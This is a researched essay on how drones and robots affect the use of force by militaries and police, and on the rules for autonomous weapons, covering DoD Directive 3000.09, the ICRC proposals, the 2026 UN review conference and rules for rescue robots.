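Suppose a president values the result of an attack at 5 points, each expected death among the country's own soldiers at −10 and all other drawbacks together at −1. A commando raid with one expected death scores 5 − 10 − 1 = −6, so the president doesn't order it. A drone strike with the same result puts no soldiers at risk and scores 5 − 1 = 4, so the president orders it. Now suppose either attack would also kill ten bystanders. If the president counts each of their deaths at just −0.5, the drone strike scores 4 − 5 = −1, and the president doesn't order it either. Removing the risk to a country's own soldiers is therefore most dangerous when its leaders care little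 about the people on the other side.

Reducing the risk to soldiers can also make it easier to use force for good ends. A government that refuses to stop a massacre because its soldiers might die may agree to do so with drones. The objection therefore holds only if fear of casualties was preventing more bad attacks than good ones. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023) describes the effect cautiously, writing that armed drones "may lower political thresholds" by making force seem less risky to the country that uses it.

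### The record of American drone campaigns

The American drone campaign in Pakistan fits this pattern. *The New Way of War* (Gross, 2016) cites counts by the New America Foundation, a think tank, of ten American drone strikes there from 2004 to 2007, then 36 in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010. The United States was not at war with Pakistan, and it is hard to imagine it carrying out 122 commando raids there in one year. A single raid by American troops on a Pakistani village in September 2008 caused an outcry.

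But the number of strikes then fell to 73, 48 and 27 over the next three years, although drones had not become scarcer or riskier to use. Drones made the campaign possible, but its size depended on other factors, such as the number of available targets and pressure from critics.

The safety of a country's own forces has also affected legal arguments about who may authorise force. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves. The Obama administration continued its operations in Libya past that limit in 2011. Koh (2011), then the State Department's legal adviser, told senators in *Libya and War Powers* that these were not the kind of hostilities the law covered. One of his four reasons was that American forces had suffered no casualties and faced no threat of significant ones. The operations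 included strikes by Predator drones, which, as Slate (2011) noted, had no pilots on board for Libyan soldiers to kill.

The Trump administration made a similar argument in November 2025 about its attacks on boats that it accused of smuggling drugs. An official told the Washington Examiner that drones carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans (*Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*, 2025). The administration had also told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with the cartels. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, considers the two claims together an attempt to avoid the law's time limit.

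More than 60 people had died in the boat strikes by the end of the 60 days, when the law would normally have required a vote. By September 2026, the toll was at least 231 in 69 strikes, according to CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026). CBS News' *Another U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat kills 4, SOUTHCOM says* (2026) reported four more deaths in October. Most of the deaths therefore came after the 60 days had ended.

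In both episodes, officials cited the safety of their own forces to argue that the 60-day limit did not apply, although Koh also urged the senators to approve the Libya operation. Neither episode proves that the attacks would have stopped without drones. Koh's precedents include Lebanon in 1983, where the Reagan administration denied that there were hostilities even after attacks had killed four marines, so presidents evidently resist this law even when Americans are dying. The law also need not have this gap. Just Security points out that administrations of both parties have routinely reported airstrikes as hostilities when no American was in danger.

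### What surveys and wargames measured

*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* notes that for years critics had little more than anecdotes to support the claim that drones make it easier to use force. In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke tested the claim with survey experiments that described a possible attack and varied whether drones or ground troops would carry it out. People were more willing to support force when it put no troops at risk.

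However, participants who read that a government was sending troops may have assumed that the mission's stakes or dangers were unusual. Other researchers therefore repeated the design in three experiments but told participants that the weather had determined whether the attack used drones or troops. Support for the two kinds of attack then did not differ. This weakens the claim that the public prefers drone attacks as such. It is weaker evidence about leaders, who may fear how voters will react once soldiers have died.

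Lin-Greenberg (2018), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran nearly identical wargames in which national security professionals decided how to respond after an enemy shot down an aircraft. He told some groups that the aircraft had a crew and others that it was a drone. The groups that had lost a drone escalated less, he wrote in War on the Rocks. He concludes that drones lead countries to use force more often but help keep crises from growing.

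On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) attributes the absence of a wider war to the drone having nobody aboard. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

Whether drones make war less likely depends on whether they reduce the risk of each mission by more than they increase the number of missions. Suppose a country flies ten risky missions a year with crews, and each has a 2 per cent chance of starting a wider conflict. The expected number of conflicts is 0.2 a year. If drones lead the country to fly 40 missions a year, the risk of each has to fall to 0.5 per cent to keep the total the same. Nobody has measured the number of missions or the risk of each well enough to make this calculation for a real country.

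The restraint also applies only to the loss of a drone, not to the damage a drone does. In January 2020, an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran responded by firing ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops. Commanders also do not always want the safer option. According to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019), some of Lin-Greenberg's players chose a crewed bomber over a similar uncrewed one because it showed "skin in the game". The players' choices may not predict those of Chinese or Russian officers.

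### Replies to the objection

Several defenders of drones argue that the same objection would apply to helmets, which also make fighting safer, yet hardly anyone wants soldiers to take them off so that politicians will hesitate to use force. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes this comparison and adds that American pilots were already fairly safe. The United States last lost many combat aircraft to enemy fire in the Vietnam War, so replacing crewed jets with drones lowered an already small risk.

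This reply is good where a drone replaces a jet, but weaker where the alternative was a commando raid or no action, as it often was in Pakistan. A legislature could also address the critics' concern without putting soldiers back in danger. It could require a vote on every lasting campaign, whether or not its own forces are at risk, and publish the number of people killed. These measures would restore some of the political restraint on using force.

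Riesen replies that every technology that makes war safer raises the same worry, and that how far each one lowers the threshold for using force is an empirical question. He is right that the objection applies equally to remotely controlled vehicles. People flew the drones over Pakistan and Libya, and that did nothing to address the worry.

### Dallas and San Francisco

American police have also faced the objection that robots make force easier to use, in their case over machines they already owned. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) lists wheeled and tracked bomb-disposal robots, drones and the four-legged Spot, which the New York and Los Angeles police have adopted.

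On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and barricaded himself in a college building. After negotiations failed, the police attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated it. The explosion killed him. This was apparently the first time American police had used a robot to kill a suspect. Police Chief David Brown said that other options would have put officers in grave danger. The robot was not an autonomous weapon, as the Future of Life Institute stressed, because a person controlled every significant movement.

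The law professor Ryan Calo told PoliceOne (2016) that he saw little difference between using the robot and using a sniper. He said officers do not have to risk their lives when someone remains a lethal danger, and he thought no court would find a legal problem. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

Critics can accept all of this and still ask whether the robot led police to kill sooner. Police may generally use deadly force only to prevent death or serious injury. If a robot lets officers stay behind cover, they may have more time to negotiate, or could send it in with tear gas instead. But Johnson was still armed, had already killed five people and said he had planted bombs. Without the robot, the police might have waited him out, or stormed the room and lost more officers, and it is impossible to tell from one case which was more likely.

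San Francisco tried to decide in advance when police could use robots to kill. A California law of 2021 requires police forces to get local approval for military-style equipment, and in November 2022 the city's police proposed a policy that allowed killing with robots only when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would work as well. The police said they had no plans to fit the robots with guns but might use explosive charges. On 29 November, the city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three, after adding a rule that only a few senior officers could authorise such an attack. Protests followed, and on 6 December the board reversed itself and banned lethal use for the time being.

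Under the proposal, a person would have steered the robot and set off the charge, though opponents spoke of "killer robots". The two sides disagreed about whether police would use such robots only in rare emergencies. Comparing how often similar police forces with and without these robots kill suspects in standoffs would give better evidence than either side had, but such cases are so rare that the comparison would have to cover many forces over many years.

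### What autonomy adds

Remote control still requires people, and the number available limits how much force a government can use. Gross cites a report that the American military needed about 30 people to operate one Predator or Reaper drone and another 80 to analyse what it recorded. At that rate, 50 drones would need 5,500 people. A shortage of staff restricted American drone use over Syria in 2014.

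If software did nine tenths of this work, the same 5,500 people could run 500 aircraft. Cheap drones would reduce the other limit, money. A leader could then keep up a campaign over several countries at once, without pulling operators from one to cover another. This answers Riesen's demand for a reason to think that autonomy differs from earlier technologies. Autonomy would reduce the number of people a campaign needs, whereas an army that protects its soldiers with helmets still has to recruit them.

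With autonomous weapons, fewer people would also know about an attack. Operators and analysts can refuse an unlawful order, complain to a superior or talk to a journalist, and a campaign that needs thousands of them is hard to keep secret. A government that needed only a dozen trusted staff would face much less internal resistance. For a leader who wants to use force against the country's own citizens, this could matter more than saving money.

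Autonomous weapons could also start fighting that no leader ordered. If two countries' drones patrolled the same border and each fired when it detected a threat, a misidentification could lead to an exchange of fire before either government knew. A remote operator might make the same mistake, but could stop after the first shot and call a superior.

These effects depend on governments trusting the software. A leader who fears that an autonomous weapon will hit a school may use it less readily than a remotely piloted drone. Researchers can study drone campaigns, but so far they have no comparable record of long campaigns by weapons that choose their own targets. The argument that autonomy makes force even easier to use therefore rests mainly on this reasoning about staff.

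### Which objections single out autonomy

Horowitz, a political scientist, distinguishes the questions that remotely controlled drones already raise, such as the threshold for force, from those that autonomous weapons add. One can sort the objections by imagining that a competent, attentive operator with a clear picture and a working link replaces the software. Objections that would then disappear are about autonomy, while the rest concern distance, low cost or the way people use the machine.

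| Objection | What it is mainly about | Where the other factors matter |
|---|---|---|
| Software misjudges people or situations | Autonomy | A distant operator with a poor picture also misjudges them |
| One fault affects a whole fleet | Autonomy | A faulty display can mislead many operators at once |
| Supervisors lose track of what robots are doing | Autonomy | One person watching many cheap robots makes it worse |
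| Nobody can fairly take the blame | Autonomy | A hurried operator may also have had no real choice |
| A machine should not decide to kill | Autonomy | Artillery and mines also kill people whom nobody has seen |
| Delay, a narrow view and lost signals cause mistakes | Distance | Autonomy can reduce these mistakes |
| Killing without personal risk is unfair | Distance | Autonomy removes only what little risk the operator had left |
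| Leaders and police use force more readily | Distance and low cost | Autonomy removes the limit on operators |
| Commanders order attacks they would not ask people to make | Distance and low cost | Autonomy allows larger attacks |

The assault by 28 robots near Lyman may belong in the last row, even if people steered every one of them.

Advocates on both sides sometimes use evidence about remotely controlled weapons to settle questions about autonomous ones. A good record of remotely controlled drones does not show that software can choose targets, because people chose the targets in those attacks. The number of drone strikes in Pakistan is not an argument against autonomous weapons in particular, since a person controlled every drone and a ban on autonomous weapons would not have affected that campaign.

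## Rules on human control of robots and weapons

Most rules on autonomous weapons depend on whether a person or the software selects the target. The best-known national example is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

### What the American directive requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, as one that selects and attacks targets by itself once activated. This includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop, so the Patriot in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even when its crew is alert.

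A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, suggest which to attack first, time the shot and steer the missile. The operator can also select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model.

Both kinds of weapon must let people apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. The directive doesn't define this phrase. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how an army uses the weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A person does not have to approve each attack, because a commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where, when and against what to launch the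 weapon.

The directive is more specific about design and training. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get new instructions from the operator. Operators need training in what the system can and cannot do, and controls that show its status and let them switch functions off, both of which would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003.

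But the directive sets no minimum time for a human decision and no maximum error rate. Developers have to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, and officials decide what is acceptable. A weapon whose officer approves a target every 20 seconds is semi-autonomous, because the officer is still selecting the targets. It may get less scrutiny than a weapon that selects its own targets within narrow limits that a commander spent a week setting.

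### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before troops use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the head of research for the first decision and the head of acquisition for the second. Before troops get the weapon, the officials must verify that it has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the software, the targets or the place of use requires new approvals.

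Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, though not from ordinary testing and legal checks.

| Exempt weapons | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | A drone that homes in on a tank its operator has marked |
| Supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or massed attacks | An air-defence battery such as the Patriot |
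| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels | A gun on a supply robot that shoots down attacking drones |
| Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment | A jammer that selects enemy drones by itself |

The two defensive exemptions cover attacks on equipment but not on people, so the gun on the supply robot could not select enemy soldiers without senior approval. But military equipment includes crewed aircraft, so the air defence exemption covers the kind of weapon that killed three friendly airmen in 2003. That exemption is reasonable because an incoming missile may leave an operator no time to select it, but supervision is also least reliable when time is that short.

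The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers this a significant loophole. It also notes that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019, when the directive was about seven years old, that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that required it, or developers had designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. Congress has since passed a law on notification of waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. This should make it harder to use waivers unnoticed.

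### Pressure to change the directive in 2026

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, but the 2023 rules may no longer be in force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

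A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would protect soldiers and allies if a revision sped up the use of new weapons, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement.

The Pentagon had already been removing other limits. In January, Hegseth required companies supplying AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the decision as a clear sign that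 the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because rejecting a supplier's limits does not by itself change the army's own limits. But the directive is a policy, not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. A supplier that accepts any lawful use therefore cannot rely on the directive's restrictions lasting as long as its contract.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make some of the restrictions permanent and write the review procedure into law, the Arms Control Association reports. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon would keep a database of failures and near misses. The bill would also ban the use of autonomy in any decision to launch a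 nuclear weapon. Both chambers of Congress still had to agree on a final bill.

A literal reading of the requirement that people be able to intervene would rule out a drone that selects its own target after losing its link, because nobody could stop it. Under a looser reading, a stop button that works only while the radio does would be enough. The bill would also give more responsibility to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two thirds.

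Reviewers' workload is likely to grow. The Pentagon plans to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes together under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Policies in Russia, Ukraine and allied countries

Russia says that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. In a 2024 paper for the UN talks, it argued that negotiators must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to the legal news service Jurist. Russia's position would let it use weapons that select their own targets, as long as the attacks are otherwise lawful. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia already has such a weapon, the V2U drone, which can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

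Ukraine doesn't appear to have published an equivalent of the American directive. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". According to Just Security, when Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators still selected the targets on their screens, and software could keep the drones on course if the signal failed. The American directive would probably class those drones as semi-autonomous. But one operation doesn't establish a national policy, especially when the army is under pressure to save soldiers.

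America's allies use similar but not identical language. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several versions. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement, which Australia did not sign.

These phrases could lead to different decisions about the same weapon. A commander can exercise judgement before launch and have no influence afterwards, whereas "control" more naturally suggests that someone can still redirect or stop the weapon. But no phrase is enough to decide whether a weapon is acceptable until a government attaches requirements to it, such as how long a drone may search.

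### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed rules for autonomous weapons in May 2021. It would ban those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban those designed or used to attack people, partly because of the objection that a machine should not decide to kill. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits.

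Government experts have been working on their own draft in talks under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The table compares the ICRC's proposals with the experts' 2025 working draft.

| Subject | ICRC proposals | UN working draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons to ban | Unpredictable weapons, and any that target people | Weapons that nobody could use in line with the laws of war |
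| Permitted targets | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks | Limits on types of target where the law requires them |
| Area and duration | Limits on both, and on the scale of use, so that a person can judge and control each attack | Similar limits where the law requires them |
| Civilians nearby | Use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | No general requirement that civilians be absent |
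| Supervision | A person can supervise effectively, and intervene or switch the weapon off in time | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |

The ICRC and the draft differ most on whether robots may target people. The ICRC would forbid an armed robot from selecting enemy soldiers as targets even when no civilians are nearby, while the draft would allow it if the robot could obey the laws of war. The ICRC's rule is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on how well the software can distinguish a fighter from a civilian, or a wounded soldier from one waiting to attack.

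The rule on objects would also prevent autonomous weapons from selecting many of the vehicles that armies most want to attack. A tank is a military target by nature, but a pickup truck becomes one only through its use, for example when it carries ammunition. Under the ICRC's proposals, a drone could therefore hunt tanks by itself, but a person would have to select each of the ordinary trucks on which much of an army's supply depends.

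Limits on area and duration keep the situation close to what the commander expected. If a vehicle can travel at speed *v*, then after time *t* it may be anywhere in a circle with an area of

π × (*v* × *t*)²

A tank travelling at 30 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within a circle of 0.8 square kilometres after one minute, and within one of 314 square kilometres after 20 minutes. The second area is 400 times as large and may include villages that the commander never considered.

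### The Review Conference of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, the UN convention's member states ended a Review Conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a few objections can block a proposal that most members support. Jurist reports that the United States and Russia were among those that opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

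The conference instead gave the group of experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The members will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework after the experts finish drafting, and the experts can recommend either one.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama together led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, while Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. A government that is open to negotiations may still reject the resulting treaty.

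Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC said it regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots criticised it for delaying a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The UN had hoped in 2023 to have a binding treaty by 2026. The new timetable doesn't guarantee a treaty by 2028, since the same countries can object again.

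### The case for and against a treaty

The United States prefers voluntary norms to immediate treaty bans, and Russia argues from existing law. Together, their positions make a reasonable case against acting quickly. The rules of distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon, including autonomous ones. A treaty written around today's machines could also ban a future weapon that would spare more civilians than soldiers do, or a defence that has to react faster than a person can.

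Supporters of a treaty reply that existing laws were not designed for automated targeting. These laws set no maximum duration or area for a search, so a commander who launches a drone to search a province for a week might claim to have obeyed them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argues that failing to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed as the technology advances. Voluntary norms could include the same limits as a treaty, but an army could drop them when they became inconvenient.

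Another obstacle is that governments have no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Whether a machine meets a definition can also depend on how an army uses it. The American arms company Anduril makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to approve each attack (Just Security).

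An inspector could not tell from the outside whether an army had kept that approval step, and an army might remove it with a software update. Records of how a weapon selected its targets would help investigators afterwards if the weapon survived or had sent the records back. Verification is therefore a serious problem for a treaty, but also a problem for existing laws and voluntary norms.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the UN convention, as governments did for the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. No single country could then block the text, but countries that stayed out would not be bound by it. The United States and Russia never joined the mine treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left it because of the threat from Russia. Some countries might also leave such a ban if they feared a neighbour that had never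 joined. The mine treaty still led many countries to destroy their stocks, so a treaty without the largest military powers can do some good.

### Three weapons under the rules

The rules differ most for weapons that choose their own targets. Neither the ICRC's proposals nor the UN draft is in force, so the table shows what they would mean if governments adopted them.

| Weapon | American directive of 2023 | ICRC proposals | UN working draft, 2025 |
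|---|---|---|---|
| Armed robot that an operator drives, aims and fires | Allowed without senior review | Not covered | Not covered |
| Drone that completes an attack on a target a person chose | Allowed without senior review | Probably not covered if it stays with that target | Probably not covered if it stays with that target |
| Drone that searches for and chooses its own target | Allowed after two senior approvals, or with a waiver | Banned against people, and limited against military objects | Allowed if its users keep enough judgement and control |

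The remotely driven machine-gun robot that Reuters watched in the Kharkiv region would not need senior approval under the American directive, because its operator selects the targets. The directive doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, including through a wire, so it probably wouldn't cover an explosive fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers until impact. The pilot must still obey the laws of war, but the directive's requirements for clear controls would not apply, even though a poor video picture can lead a person to attack the wrong target.

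The directive expressly classes a drone as semi-autonomous if it guides itself to a target that an operator has selected. If the drone loses sight of a marked tank behind smoke, it has to break off the attack or get new instructions from the operator. If jamming has cut the link, it can only break off. Picking a similar tank instead would be a new selection, which the drone's semi-autonomous status would not cover.

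Just Security describes a harder case, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover and could be anywhere in a circle of 314 square kilometres. It is unclear whether the drones are allowed to search for them one by one. Another unit may have the same model of tank. Unless the software can tell the original tanks from others, the drones would in effect be searching for a class of target, which would make them autonomous under the directive.

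American policy allows drones that choose their own targets, although it makes approval harder. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version of the policy, it told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. There are no reports that American forces have used a fully autonomous weapon for attack, but the Pentagon has not directly denied it.

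Under the ICRC's proposals, a drone that chooses its own targets could never select a soldier. It could select a tank, but only in an area without civilians, for a limited time, and while someone could supervise it and switch it off. Jamming would prevent that supervision. Advocates want these drones largely because of jamming, so the ICRC's limits would be hardest to meet where the drones would be most useful to an army.

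### What governs rescue robots

None of these rules applies to an unarmed rescue robot. The American directive expressly excludes unarmed vehicles, whether a person or software drives them. An army could therefore send a fully autonomous robot to carry a wounded soldier without the senior review, although a failure could kill the soldier. Ordinary safety and procurement rules would still apply.

Aviation law places the clearest limits on rescue drones. The standard US rules for small civilian drones require the crew to keep the aircraft in sight and limit each pilot to one drone at a time, a legal fan-out of one, even if the software could handle more. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive both rules and has a faster procedure for emergencies. Public agencies can also operate under separate FAA authorisations. In August 2025, the FAA proposed general rules for flights beyond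 the pilot's sight, which would replace many of the individual waivers.

These rules protect other aircraft and people on the ground. They do not require a test of whether a drone can recognise a survivor. The FAA does not regulate flights inside buildings. In the European Union, national rules govern search and rescue and firefighting flights by or for public authorities, unless a member state chooses to apply the common aviation rules.

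Ground robots have no equivalent of aviation law, but general workplace and product safety rules apply. A new EU machinery regulation, due to take effect in January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines to let a supervisor monitor and stop them remotely. This requirement suits a robot in a warehouse better than one under a collapsed building, where the signal may fail.

Responders have written some standards themselves. The American standard NFPA 2400 covers how fire and police services organise drone programmes, qualify pilots and maintain equipment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology developed tests of how well robots and their operators climb stairs, handle objects and read signs through a camera, and the standards body ASTM has adopted them. A rescue service can use the results to choose a robot or train its operators, but the tests set no general pass mark and no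 limit on autonomy.

The EU's AI Act classes software that sorts emergency patients or sets priorities for dispatching rescuers as high-risk, a category that requires human oversight. The act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover triage software used only on the battlefield.

Many decisions inside a disaster zone seem to have no specific rule. No widely adopted standard covers when a ground robot that loses its signal should wait, return or continue, or what it must tell a survivor before it leaves. Murphy and Woods's laws offer principles for both, but they are not binding. No general rule appears to require a person to confirm that a building is empty before software removes it from the search, so each rescue service has to set its own.
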